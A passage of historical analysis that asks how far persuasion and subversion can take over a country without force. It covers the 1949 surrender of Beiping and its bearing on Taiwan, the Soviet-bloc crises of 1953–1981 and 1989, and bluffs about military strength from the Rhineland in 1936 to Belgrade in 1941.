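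These gains depended on Fu having no way out. Before the encirclement, no one had persuaded him to offer more than a coalition. In Tianjin, the commander refused to surrender, and the communists took the city by force, with heavy losses. Persuasion therefore complemented force in January. The comparison between November and January is imperfect because Mao wasn't trying to reach an agreement in November. He was using the prospect of one to keep Fu in place, so persuasion also helped create the military position that later made Fu yield.

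Mao publicly called Zhang Dongsun the key to the city's peaceful liberation. Dai is sceptical, and the order of events supports her, since Zhang set out only after Fu had lost his western army. His trip may have made the surrender quicker and less bitter, but he probably could not have obtained one in November, when Fu still had that army.

The party kept its promises only in part. Fu became minister of water resources and died in Beijing in 1974. By Dai's count, non-communists held nine of the fifteen seats in the first cabinet. But Zhang fell out with Mao in the early 1950s and lost his home at the university. In 1966, Red Guards ransacked the house where he was living. Dai thinks the officials who had reassured the intellectuals may have been sincere but later lacked the power to keep their word. The city had given up its army, so nobody there could hold the party to its promises.

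### The "Beiping model" and Taiwan

In March 1949 Mao told his party's Central Committee that there were three ways to deal with the remaining Nationalist forces. The Tianjin way was to fight them, the Beiping way was to make them accept reorganisation, and the Suiyuan way was to leave them alone for a while. He said the Beiping way had become more likely to work, but that the army must still prepare first of all to fight.

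Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, takes a similar view of Taiwan, which the People's Republic claims but has never ruled. In *和平统一台湾的三种可能情形* (Hu, 2026), or "Three possible scenarios for peacefully unifying Taiwan", he writes that he doesn't believe peaceful unification will happen without the strong involvement of force. He points out that Beiping yielded only after the fall of Zhangjiakou and Tianjin had isolated it. He considers the model's logic permanent, though he hopes that unifying Taiwan will require less military preparation.

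Hu would count three scenarios as broadly peaceful. In the first, Taiwan's government accepts Chinese rule after extreme military pressure and perhaps some local fighting. In the second, pressure and changing public opinion gradually move Taiwan away from the United States. The third is a short war that the United States stays out of.

Chinese leaders have recently spoken more softly. Xi Jinping urged peaceful "reunification" on 12 November 2026 without mentioning force, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026), and Taipei firmly rebuffed him. In October 2025 Wang Huning, a senior leader responsible for Taiwan policy, listed seven benefits of unification, including economic growth and security. Master Insight's *海峽兩岸發展* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong, describes the combination of such speeches with the military exercises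 of April and December 2025 as a strategy of kindness and intimidation. The December exercise practised a blockade. Fu faced a similar combination, but the Communists had also captured nearby Tianjin before he surrendered, and China has not yet made a comparable seizure from Taiwan.

A public discussion of terms has also begun. In August and September 2026 the Taiwanese scholar Ci-Ze Li published three essays on a mainland blog about what Taiwan should demand under "one country, two systems", the arrangement Beijing devised for Hong Kong. *Would Beijing Accept Taiwan on These Terms?* (Jia, Yuan and Wang, 2026) reports that Li wants Taiwan to keep its elections, its own final courts and a locally controlled defence force. A spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office welcomed the discussion but did not accept the terms (Xinhua, *Mainland welcomes growing discussion in Taiwan*, 2026).

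Li's defence force resembles Fu's early demand to keep his troops. Scholars at a seminar in Beijing that September proposed twelve points closer to what Fu eventually got, including a takeover by the Chinese army and the disbanding of Taiwan's forces. Taiwanese security officials, quoted in SETN's *解放軍接管台灣？* (2026), said that this did not fit Beijing's talk of peace. They noted that the twelve points were not official policy, but accused Beijing of trying to make it seem that Taiwanese society had begun to discuss unification.

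### How Taiwanese and foreign analysts answer

On 12 November 2026, 260 academics and other experts in Taiwan, led by the former Nationalist legislator Ting Shou-chung, called for negotiations on a final political settlement. Newtalk's *邱垂正反問：為何不認清中共本質？* (金, 2026) reports that Chiu Chui-cheng, who heads the government's Mainland Affairs Council, replied that Taiwan would talk as an equal but would not trade its sovereignty or freedom for dialogue. Four days later the council's spokesman dismissed the group as old gentlemen discussing surrender. He said Taiwan could have surrendered in 1949 if it had wanted to, according to the headline of SETN's *要投降1949就可以投降了* (2026).

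*Spy games*, Richard McGregor's 2025 article in The Australian Financial Review, reports that Taiwanese scholars increasingly look to Beiping to understand Xi's strategy. One scholar told McGregor that planting a spy among the enemy was "the cheapest way to win". Taiwan charged 64 people with spying for China in 2024, and Beijing courts local politicians and religious associations with trips to the mainland. These efforts resemble the communists' work around Fu, although the people charged were not necessarily convicted, and those who took the trips are not necessarily agents.

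Vincent So, in The Interpreter's *The Beiping model* (2025), thinks that China could absorb Taiwan by slowly wearing down its political cohesion. In his view, Beijing needs to convince the Taiwanese that unification is unavoidable, but not that it is just. This would work by lowering Taiwan's estimate of its chance of staying independent, as in the yield-or-resist condition. But So puts much less weight on military action than Hu does, and the events of 1948–49 favour Hu, because Fu lost confidence as his army collapsed.

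### A strait, an electorate and possible rescue

Mao's soldiers reached Beiping on foot, but a Chinese army would have to cross a strait about 180 kilometres wide to reach Taiwan. A blockade might still isolate the island. *Chinese Military Thinking on Siege Warfare* (2026) explains that "encirclement" in Chinese military writing can mean the general strategic position of an army or government as well as a battlefield manoeuvre. But a blockade would give other countries time to respond, and it would be harder to tell when Taiwan had run out of options.

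Fu could decide for his whole garrison, so the communists needed to influence only him and the few people he trusted. A Taiwanese president who signed a similar agreement would face a legislature, a free press and voters. McGregor puts support for unification, now or later, at less than 7 percent. Many in Beiping disliked the Nationalists and hoped for something better, whereas Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong from 2019 showed most Taiwanese what they might expect under its rule. In a paper described in the Lowy Institute's *After annexation*, Chinese scholars admitted that opposition to unification had deepened in Taiwan and that Hong Kong's system would suit the island badly. The paper soon disappeared from the Chinese internet. But democracy also gives an outside power more people to influence, and since 2024 opposing parties have held Taiwan's presidency and controlled its legislature.

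Fu had no hope of rescue, because Chiang's main army in central China was being destroyed that same winter. Its last units fell on 10 January, the day the second round of talks ended. Taiwan hopes for American help, and one of its security officials told McGregor that it had no plan B. *The unfinished Chinese civil war* (Pearls and Irritations, 2020), an excerpt from an analysis for the Lowy Institute, suggests that Beijing might do best to deter or defeat American forces first and then press Taiwan to negotiate. Hu likewise expects Taiwanese politics to shift once people there believe that the United States won't fight. Norway's politicians gave way in June 1940, after their allies had left. A persuader who convinced Taiwan that help would never come might get some of the same effect earlier, but Taiwan's leaders could check the claim with Washington.

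## Soviet force and the threat of it in Eastern Europe, 1953–1981

By the early 1950s the communist governments of Eastern Europe had their own police, armies and newspapers, and had silenced most of their organised opponents. If subversion had given them secure control of their countries, they should have been able to keep it without foreign soldiers. Four crises tested whether they could. In East Germany, Hungary and Poland much of the population turned against the government, and in Czechoslovakia the party leaders began to relax their control.

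| Crisis | Trigger | Troops | Deaths | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, June 1953 | Higher work quotas | About 20,000 Soviet soldiers and 8,000 East German police troops | At least 55 | Walter Ulbricht stayed in power |
| Hungary, October–November 1956 | A student march that ended in shooting | About 30,000 Soviet soldiers at first, then up to 17 divisions | About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers | János Kádár replaced Imre Nagy |
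| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Reforms by the party's own leaders | About 165,000 Soviet and allied soldiers at first, up to half a million later | About 137 Czechoslovak civilians by the end of the year | Gustáv Husák replaced Alexander Dubček in April 1969 |
| Poland, 1980–81 | Strikes and the rise of the Solidarity trade union | Polish army and police; Soviet divisions at the border | More than 100 under martial law | General Wojciech Jaruzelski suppressed Solidarity |

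### East Germany, June 1953

After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors thought Ulbricht, the East German party leader, was imposing socialism too fast, and in early June they made him change course. The party promised concessions to farmers, shopkeepers and the churches, but it kept a 10 percent rise in work quotas, which in effect cut workers' pay. Building workers in East Berlin went on strike on 16 June. By the next day strikes and protests had spread to some 700 places, and many demonstrators demanded free elections.

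The East German government had more than 100,000 men in a militarised police force, but Soviet tanks did the most to end the uprising. The party leaders sheltered at the Soviet headquarters in Berlin while the Soviet commandant declared a state of emergency. One of them, Rudolf Herrnstadt, recalled the Soviet high commissioner saying that a Western radio station was reporting that East Germany no longer had a government, and that the report was almost true.

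The uprising probably saved Ulbricht's job. Moscow had been considering replacing him, but removing him afterward would have looked like giving in to the crowd. He withdrew the new quotas and expelled his rivals, Herrnstadt among them.

### Hungary, 1956

Students marched through Budapest on 23 October 1956 to demand reforms, and that evening shooting broke out at the radio building. Ernő Gerő, the party leader, asked Moscow for troops, and they entered the city before dawn. The Soviets sent tanks with too few infantry to fight in narrow streets. Their arrival turned a revolt against the secret police into a war against a foreign army. Much of the Hungarian army stayed neutral or changed sides. The party made Nagy, a popular reform communist, prime minister, and he arranged a ceasefire on 28 October. Soviet troops left the capital within days.

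Soviet soldiers did not save Gerő's government. The force was too small, and Moscow seems to have expected a show of strength to be enough. Once the soldiers left Budapest, the old order collapsed quickly. The ruling party dissolved itself, banned parties reappeared, and local councils took over the towns.

Soviet leaders agreed on 30 October to negotiate a withdrawal from Hungary, then decided the next day to invade. Historians still argue about why they changed their minds. Crowds had lynched secret policemen in Budapest, the unrest could have spread to neighbouring countries, and a retreat might have looked like a second defeat just after Britain and France had attacked Egypt. On 1 November, with more Soviet troops already crossing the border, Nagy announced that Hungary was neutral and leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

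Kádár was a minister in Nagy's government. He praised the uprising in a radio speech broadcast on 1 November, then disappeared from Budapest. The Soviets flew him to Moscow, where, according to a Soviet official's notes, he warned the Soviet leadership on 2 November that military force would destroy the Hungarian communists' moral standing. He still agreed to lead a new government.

On the night of 3 November Soviet officers arrested Nagy's defence minister at talks about withdrawing their troops. The assault on Budapest began a few hours later. Soon after five in the morning, a radio station announced that Kádár had formed a "Revolutionary Workers' and Peasants' Government", which was asking for Soviet help. The broadcast came from Soviet Ukraine, and Kádár reached Budapest only on 7 November, in a Soviet convoy.

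Moscow had set up the Terijoki government in much the same way in 1939, but this time the Soviet army captured the capital. Kádár had little more support in Hungary that week than Kuusinen had in Finland. Workers' councils kept strikes going into the winter, about 200,000 people fled the country, and the new government executed more than 200, including Nagy. Kádár later won some acceptance with an amnesty and better living standards, and he led the party until 1988. By then many Hungarians preferred him to the likely alternatives. But he had needed the Soviet army to survive his first months in power, and it stayed in Hungary throughout his rule.

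### The KGB in Prague

Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968. He ended censorship and promised "socialism with a human face", in what became known as the Prague Spring. Unlike Nagy, he did not propose to leave the Warsaw Pact, and *Why Dubcek Fell* describes his party as still faithful to its alliances and ideology. Moscow tried for months to stop him without invading. It summoned him to meetings, held military exercises in his country and sent in the KGB.

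In May 1968, KGB head Yuri Andropov sent 15 agents to Czechoslovakia to target the intellectual elite, according to the Associated Press' *KGB targeted intellectuals in 1968 Czechoslovakia*. The agents were "illegals", who lived under false identities and had no visible link to the Soviet Union. The KGB called the campaign Operation Progress, and a Czech researcher told the AP that it was the first such operation against a Warsaw Pact ally.

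The evidence comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied files and defected to Britain in 1992. Radio Prague's *UK-held Mitrokhin archives reveal details of KGB operation against Prague Spring* lists the agents' targets:

- Charles University;
- the two small parties that the communists allowed to exist beside their own;
- a club of about 15,000 politically active people who belonged to no party;
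- the head of Czechoslovak television, and writers such as Milan Kundera and Pavel Kohout.

The KGB also tried to produce evidence that the West was behind the reforms. In July, for instance, the Soviet press heavily publicized a cache of American weapons that the KGB had apparently planted near the West German border.

Maschmeyer uses this operation as the only case from before the digital age in his 2024 book, *Subversion*. The KGB neither removed Dubček nor changed his policy, and Moscow invaded after subversion had failed. Martin (2024) finds the book's account of this failure convincing in a review titled *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power*.

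### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer's name for the trade-off between speed, intensity and control is the subversive trilemma. It arises because subverters work through institutions that other people built and run. This creates three difficulties, which Maschmeyer (2022) describes in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*:

- *Speed.* Agents need time to learn how an institution works and where it is weak.
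- *Intensity.* An institution that could change a country's course is usually well guarded. A bigger effect also requires access to more of it, so there is more to learn and more to hide.
- *Control.* Agents never fully understand or command the institution they are using. It may do nothing, or do something that they did not want.

Increasing an operation's speed, ambition or control tends to reduce the other two, and trying to increase two at once reduces the third much more. An operation that is both quick and ambitious will therefore probably become hard to control.

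In 1968 Dubček's party called a congress for 9 September, at which the reformers expected to vote Moscow's allies out of the leadership. That gave the KGB's illegals less than four months to influence a movement that included students, writers, broadcasters and much of the ruling party. According to Martin, they acted faster and more intensely but had less control. The planted evidence may have done more to alarm Soviet leaders than to discredit Dubček at home.

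Martin is less convinced that the case supports a general theory. He notes that the book does not examine American operations in Latin America from the same period, which many would say often achieved regime change. The objection is fair, but those operations are weaker evidence that subversion can work without force, because several worked through the target country's own army, as the coup in Iran had. Martin also calls Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 a huge exception to the failure of its "hybrid war" against Ukraine, but Russian soldiers carried it out.

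Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, criticised Maschmeyer's earlier article on hacking, *The Subversive Trilemma*, in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). He argues that the trade-offs it describes apply to nearly any operation, including a bombing raid, so they are not unique to subversion. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers can choose how much of it they need. He also thinks Maschmeyer pays too little attention to attacks that reach thousands of targets at once and to the combined effect of many small operations, and dismisses AI too quickly.

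Healey is probably right that soldiers face the same trade-offs, but an army can partly overcome them by being large. In August 1968 Warsaw Pact troops occupied Czechoslovakia within about a day, which the KGB's 15 agents could not have done however long they took.

### A successful invasion without a government

Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops entered Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968. The Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks. Martin thinks subversion finally worked once the invasion was under way, because the pro-Moscow defence minister, Martin Dzúr, ordered the army not to resist.

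Dzúr had other reasons to give that order. The Soviet defence minister reportedly telephoned him that night and threatened to hang him if his soldiers fired a shot. Dubček's party leadership also told people not to resist, because it thought defending the country was impossible. Somebody would therefore probably have given the order even if Moscow had had no friends in the ministry. At most, Dzúr's presence made it quicker and more certain.

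Moscow's political plan failed the same night. A group of pro-Soviet leaders had secretly written to Brezhnev asking for help. They were supposed to win a majority in the Presidium, the party's top body, then welcome the troops and form a new government. Instead the Presidium voted seven to four to condemn the invasion, and the radio broadcast its statement. Soviet soldiers arrested Dubček and several colleagues and flew them out of the country. When the pro-Soviet group proposed a government under one of its members, Alois Indra, President Ludvík Svoboda refused to appoint it. On 22 August the reformers held their party congress early, in a factory in occupied Prague.

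The Soviet army could hold Prague but, like the Germans in Oslo in 1940, could not find a government that people would obey. The Soviets could have ruled through their own officers, as Terboven did in Norway, but instead they pressured the leaders they had just arrested.

Svoboda flew to Moscow on 23 August and insisted that Dubček take part in the talks. Three days later all but one of the Czechoslovak leaders there signed the secret Moscow Protocol, which Mlynar (1980), one of the signers, reprints in *Nightfrost in Prague*. They agreed to annul the factory congress, restore control of the press, dismiss some reformers and protect officials who had sided with the Soviets. In return Dubček went home as party leader, and Moscow promised to withdraw its troops once the situation was "normal". In October his government signed a treaty that let Soviet troops stay with no end date.

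The CIA's *Czechoslovakia* (1970) divides what followed into two stages. Moscow prepared to restore its control from September 1968 to March 1969, and restored it from April to September 1969. During the first stage Dubček's government undid many of its reforms, hoping to save the rest, and the public slowly lost faith in the government. In late March crowds celebrating an ice hockey victory over the Soviet Union attacked Soviet offices and barracks. Moscow sent its deputy foreign minister and defence minister to demand order, and on 17 April the party replaced Dubček with Husák, a former ally of his. Husák expelled more than 300,000 party members.

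The Czechoslovak party made this change by its own procedures and with almost no violence, after Moscow worked on frightened and ambitious people inside the leadership. Moscow had tried this with the same leadership before August with little success, but by April it had tens of thousands of soldiers in the country. Without that context, the change could look like successful subversion. The CIA found Soviet leaders "fallible in [their] tactics but certain in [their] objectives", and the army gave them eight months to correct their mistakes.

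### Poland, 1980–1981

Polish workers went on strike in the summer of 1980 after meat prices rose. On 31 August the government allowed them to form independent trade unions, and Solidarity, led by the electrician Lech Wałęsa, soon had about ten million members. In Moscow that October, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told other leaders of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU), "We cannot lose Poland", as Baltic Worlds' *The CPSU Politburo and the Polish Crisis 1980—1981* (2011) reports.

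Much of the evidence on what Moscow then did is in *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982*, a collection introduced by Byrne. As early as August 1980, Soviet planners had drafted a plan to send troops into Poland under cover of exercises to help the Polish army and police with a crackdown. In early December Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer who spied for the CIA, reported that Jaruzelski, then defence minister, had told his ministry to approve the entry of 18 Soviet, Czechoslovak and East German divisions. The Poles who knew about the plan were very depressed.

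Soviet troops did not intervene in Poland. Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December 1980, and the Polish party leader, Stanisław Kania, promised them that he would deal with Solidarity himself. Six days later Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the Soviet leadership's commission on Poland, told the CPSU Politburo (1980) that the meeting had been extremely timely.

Soviet leaders kept up the pressure on Poland. In January 1981 Marshal Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, argued that pressure would not work unless the Poles could see that forces were ready. In April Brezhnev complained to the CPSU Politburo (1981) that the Poles listened, agreed and then did nothing. Two weeks later he called for constant pressure through political contacts and military exercises, but warned against pressing so hard that the Poles would give up. In October Jaruzelski, by then also prime minister, replaced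 Kania as party leader.

When the Politburo discussed Poland on 10 December, its members did not know whether Jaruzelski would act. Nikolai Baibakov, the head of Soviet economic planning, had just returned from Warsaw and described Jaruzelski as extremely nervous and unsure of himself. The transcript, *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), shows Andropov ruling out military intervention. He said the Soviet Union could not take that risk, and would have to accept Solidarity taking control of Poland if it came to that. He expected Western sanctions and wanted to put the Soviet Union's own strength first. Gromyko and Suslov agreed that sending troops was out of the question. Suslov said doing so would be a catastrophe and would ruin years of peace diplomacy.

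Moscow still had military options. Ustinov said that the Soviet garrisons already in Poland were strengthening their defences, and Andropov wanted to protect the supply lines to Soviet forces in East Germany.

Jaruzelski declared martial law early on 13 December. Polish soldiers and police arrested Solidarity's leaders overnight, cut the telephones and put tanks on the streets. Police shot and killed nine miners at the Wujek colliery on 16 December, but most strikes ended within two weeks. According to War on the Rocks, several thousand people were imprisoned and more than 100 were killed. The Communist Party had been falling apart, and Jaruzelski ruled through a council of officers. Moscow criticised him for pushing the party aside, according to *The USSR’s Stance on the Introduction of Martial Law in Poland* (2023).

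### Did Jaruzelski prevent an invasion?

Jaruzelski insisted for the rest of his life that martial law was the lesser evil because the Soviets would otherwise have invaded. Mark Kramer argues in Byrne's collection that Moscow had decided against an invasion and that Jaruzelski was asking for Soviet troops.

There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not plan to invade Poland in December 1981. *Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981* (Kramer 1999) shows that Suslov, Gromyko, Andropov and Ustinov dominated policy on Poland. Ustinov had called sending troops impossible in late October, and the other three ruled it out on 10 December. They were talking in private and had no obvious reason to deceive one another. Kramer warns that the record is still fragmentary, and the Politburo could have changed its mind if Polish soldiers had started fighting each other.

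Kramer bases his claim that Jaruzelski asked for troops mainly on the working notebook of Viktor Anoshkin, a Soviet general and aide to Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander, who was in Warsaw that week. On 11 December, Anoshkin (1981) wrote in *The Anoshkin Notebook on the Polish Crisis* that Jaruzelski and a colleague had asked the Soviet ambassador whether Poland could count on military help. The answer was that no troops would come. That evening Jaruzelski's closest aide, General Florian Siwicki, told Kulikov that Poland could not go ahead without Soviet support and might delay by a day. Kulikov replied that the Poles had enough forces and that it was time to act.

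Accounts from senior officials support this. General Anatoly Gribkov, the Warsaw Pact's chief of staff, wrote in 1992 that Jaruzelski had repeatedly sought a guarantee of military help. Czesław Kiszczak, Jaruzelski's friend and interior minister, recalled that Jaruzelski telephoned Moscow on 12 December to ask about help from the allies and Suslov refused.

In a reply printed in the same collection, Jaruzelski caught Kramer in two serious errors:

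- Kramer quotes Andropov as saying that Jaruzelski had made martial law depend on military assistance. In the full transcript Andropov says that Jaruzelski had made it depend on *economic* assistance, and was raising the military question only indirectly.
- Kramer attributes to Jaruzelski a cry in the notebook that the refusal was "terrible news for us". The next line asks what Jaruzelski's situation is now, so somebody else was probably speaking. The page is also in Kulikov's handwriting.

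Kramer had written that this cry revealed more about Jaruzelski's position than all the other documents combined, so losing it as evidence weakens his argument. The question to the ambassador, Siwicki's plea and Kiszczak's recollection still remain.

Jaruzelski explained the telephone call differently, saying that he and Moscow were testing each other and that he wanted to know whether the Soviets would stay out. Siwicki had asked him what guarantee they had that the Soviets wouldn't come in even if Poland imposed martial law. Jaruzelski also remembered that Soviet leaders had kissed their Czechoslovak colleagues at a meeting in Bratislava in August 1968, less than three weeks before the invasion.

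Jaruzelski also told Vlasenko of RFE/RL that if martial law had depended on Soviet help, he would not have declared it after Moscow refused. This argument is not very persuasive, because a nervous leader may ask for help as a precaution, be refused and still go ahead, especially when his troops are already moving and a Soviet marshal is telling him not to wait.

The evidence suggests that Jaruzelski or his aides asked for at least a promise of Soviet troops in case martial law failed. He may also have feared an invasion if he did nothing. A ruler in his position could reasonably want Soviet troops as a last resort against a revolt and dread them otherwise. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was in the Politburo in 1981, told Polish journalists that Moscow had not threatened to intervene that December, but he later wrote to the Polish parliament that tank columns stood along the border and that Moscow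 could have used them in an extreme situation.

Polish leaders could see those divisions but had no access to the Politburo's minutes. Kramer thinks Soviet leaders may have wanted the Poles to expect an invasion that the Soviets had no plans to carry out. If so, the threat was partly a bluff, though it was backed by a real army. Poland is the only one of the four crises in which a communist government restored control with its own soldiers, which weakens the view that these governments could never keep power on their own. But it is hard to know how many Poles stayed at home because they thought the Soviets would invade if the Polish army failed.

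### 1989

In 1989 the Soviet Union still had troops in East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, including about 400,000 in East Germany. The Communist Party still held power in every Soviet republic. Lévesque (1997), in *The Enigma of 1989*, therefore thinks the most surprising event of that year was Moscow's decision to let the East European governments fall, rather than the fall itself, since earlier crises had shown those governments to be fragile.

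Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, told the United Nations in December 1988 that every nation must be free to choose its own system, and announced a partial withdrawal of Soviet troops from Eastern Europe. In Poland, Jaruzelski's government legalised Solidarity and held a partly free election in June 1989. Solidarity won all but one of the seats it was allowed to contest, and in August one of its advisers became prime minister. Moscow accepted this. In October the East German police stood aside for a huge march in Leipzig, and Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks. By the end of the year communists had lost their monopoly on power across the region. The only serious bloodshed was in Romania, where more than 1,000 people died.

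In Lévesque's account, Gorbachev believed that reformed communist parties could win support and keep control. When they could not, using force would have ruined his larger plan to end the division of Europe. Lévesque rejects the idea that Gorbachev was simply getting rid of a burden.

The withdrawal of the Soviet guarantee was one of several causes. Poland and Hungary were deep in debt, Gorbachev's example encouraged reformers, and many party officials no longer believed in the system enough to shoot people to defend it. The guarantee explains less about Romania, which had had no Soviet garrison since 1958 and whose dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had kept his distance from Moscow. He fell when his own army changed sides. So a communist government could survive for decades without Soviet troops in the country, as long as its own soldiers obeyed. In China, where the communists had won power with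 their own army, soldiers crushed the protests in Beijing in June 1989.

In December 1981 Soviet leaders were already prepared to lose Poland, but they told only each other and, at the last moment, a few Polish generals. In 1989 Gorbachev said so publicly, and everyone could then see that he did not intervene in Warsaw. If Kramer is right about 1981, the Soviet threat kept protecting these governments for years after Soviet leaders had become unwilling to carry it out, at least in Poland.

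## Bluffs about military strength

In December 1981 Polish leaders may have feared an invasion that Moscow had already ruled out, but the Soviet divisions near them were real. A state can also bluff about its strength by claiming forces it doesn't have or making weak ones look strong. If such a bluff could win control of a country, a persuader could do it without an army, as long as the target believed there was one.

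### The Rhineland, March 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, which covered all German territory west of the Rhine and a 50-kilometre-wide strip on the east bank. Hitler sent troops in on 7 March 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's *German Occupation Rhineland* (1955) puts the force at about 35,000 men, with only three battalions west of the river. France had an army of nearly 650,000, including 100,000 near the border.

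Germany publicly played down its force in the remilitarisation of the Rhineland, although people often describe the move as a bluff in which a weak Germany pretended to be strong. The German embassy in London gave a total of 36,500, including police, with no armoured units or bombers (Hansard, 1936). The true figure was probably well above that, because the army had immediately absorbed at least 30,000 state police. In *Frankreich und die Remilitarisierung des Rheinlandes*, a study of French policy in the crisis, Giro (2005) quotes German instructions telling journalists not to list the units involved. Journalists could mention that the French faced one harmless battalion training recruits at Saarbrücken, but they were not to make Germany sound frightened.

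The French overestimated the force anyway. The U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's *Rhineland Occupation* gives one French estimate of 265,000, which was probably so high because it counted paramilitaries and labour-service men as soldiers. At the end of March the war minister, General Louis Maurin, admitted to the Belgian ambassador that German secrecy made his information very imprecise. He thought Germany was spending 100 billion francs a year on arms, against 2 billion in France. Giro cites a later calculation of about 14.6 billion for Germany in 1934–35, including secret spending, and 10.4 billion for France in 1935.

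It is less clear that Hitler was bluffing about his willingness to fight. In February 1938 he told Schuschnigg, the Austrian chancellor, that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched, but he wanted to convince Schuschnigg that nobody would rescue Austria. *The First Capitulation* (Parker, 1956) quotes General Alfred Jodl as saying at Nuremberg that the French covering army could have "blown us to pieces". Jodl was on trial and trying to show that Germany had had no aggressive plans.

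The German orders suggest that the army would have fought. Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, finds that the army never had instructions to leave the Rhineland if France reacted. According to Giro, the three forward battalions were to hold prepared positions for as long as they could, and the army would then defend a line along the Roer, the Rhine and the Black Forest. However, the German war minister, Werner von Blomberg, wanted to pull the three battalions back after a few days. Giro concludes that nobody can know what Hitler would have done, but that the French would probably have met bitter resistance.

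French generals told their government that they could not enter the Rhineland without general mobilisation, which they expected to lead to war. They had no plan for a smaller operation. An election was weeks away, Britain was urging restraint, and keeping the covering army in place would have cost 30 million francs a day. Better intelligence might have changed the generals' advice, but it would not have removed these other obstacles.

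Germany gained a great deal militarily. Parker notes that it could now assemble an attack in the west, and defend itself, about a hundred miles further forward. But the Rhineland already had a German government, so there was no change of government. Hitler also needed France only to do nothing, and a takeover requires much more of its target.

### General Vuillemin's tour, August 1938

German governments hid their air force in the 1920s, and Hitler's government exaggerated its strength after 1935. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how the Germans repainted Ju 52 transport planes to look like newly built bombers and flew them in mass displays. The fighters beside them did not yet have suitable weapons. The Do 17 bomber that outpaced foreign fighters at air shows was a hand-built model, and the production version was considerably slower. The Germans also let the American aviator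 Charles Lindbergh tour their factories. He told Allied officials that fighting Germany would be foolhardy because it was so strong.

General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, visited Germany in August 1938, while the German army was holding widely publicised manoeuvres to show it was ready to invade Czechoslovakia. The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) welcomed his friendly reception as a change from worse news out of Germany. In the best-known story of the visit, a very fast new fighter, the Heinkel He 100, flew past him while his hosts talked about the production lines that were about to build it in large numbers. Those lines did not exist. The German air force didn't want the plane, and Heinkel sold a few to Japan and the Soviet Union, according to HistoryNet.

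Vuillemin warned his government that the French air force could hold out for about a week at most in a war with Germany, according to *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet* (Phillips, 2018). He was wrong about the He 100, but he was right that Germany was much stronger in the air, because most French planes were out of date. The larger falsehood was about what German bombers could do to cities, above all London. In September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, who was studying an air war against Britain for the German air force, reported that the force did not have the means to wage a decisive one.

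Foreign governments had few ways to check German claims. The Germans watched and restricted the military attachés who travelled around the country. Gordon contrasts a published budget of about 340 million reichsmarks in 1936 with a secret one of more than three billion. Germany had once used secrecy to hide how small its air force was, and that secrecy now made it hard to disprove stories that the air force was enormous. Vuillemin did visit, but his hosts chose what he saw.

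Gordon writes that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took Lindbergh's assessment to Munich that September, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler. Fear of bombing clearly mattered in London and Paris, but it is hard to say how much Vuillemin's tour added to it. The French government was already very reluctant to fight without Britain, and the German army preparing to attack Czechoslovakia was real.

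The deception worked mainly on the countries that might have defended Czechoslovakia, so it helped isolate Czechoslovakia rather than frighten its leaders directly. Germany used real divisions when it took over the Czech lands six months later.

### Khrushchev's missiles, 1957–1961

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev soon boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. In November 1958 he gave the United States, Britain and France six months to take their troops out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The following June he warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent in tanks they would burn, and that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically"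 in chorus, according to a passage from Schelling in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026).

In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of launch pads for missiles that could reach the United States. American U-2 spy planes had found little sign of more, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the United States couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere. Some American analysts expected hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

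American satellites began returning film from space that August. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first.

Some of the military strength Khrushchev claimed was real. He had hydrogen bombs, missiles that could reach Western Europe, and an army around Berlin that could have overrun the western half of the city very quickly. Yet the Western powers stayed, even while many Americans believed in the missile gap. In the same extracts, Schelling attributes this to the roughly 12,000 Allied soldiers in Berlin, who could not hold the city but whose deaths would guarantee that the fighting continued. An attack would therefore have risked a general war however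 many missiles each side had.

Khrushchev got a conference of foreign ministers and an invitation to the United States. The Berlin Wall, which went up in August 1961, stopped East Germans from leaving, but East Germany built it on its own side of the border. Khrushchev dropped his latest deadline in October, a few days before Gilpatric spoke. His boasts had given Americans a reason to build more missiles, which left him further behind. That was probably one reason he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

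### Belgrade, April 1941

Germany attacked Yugoslavia on 6 April 1941, beginning with air raids on Belgrade that killed thousands of people. On 12 April Fritz Klingenberg, a captain in the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's army, crossed the Danube by motorboat with about ten men. They drove into the city and raised a flag over the German legation at about 5 p.m. The mayor surrendered Belgrade to them about two hours later. In popular versions of the story, Klingenberg threatened the mayor with another air raid that he had no way to order.

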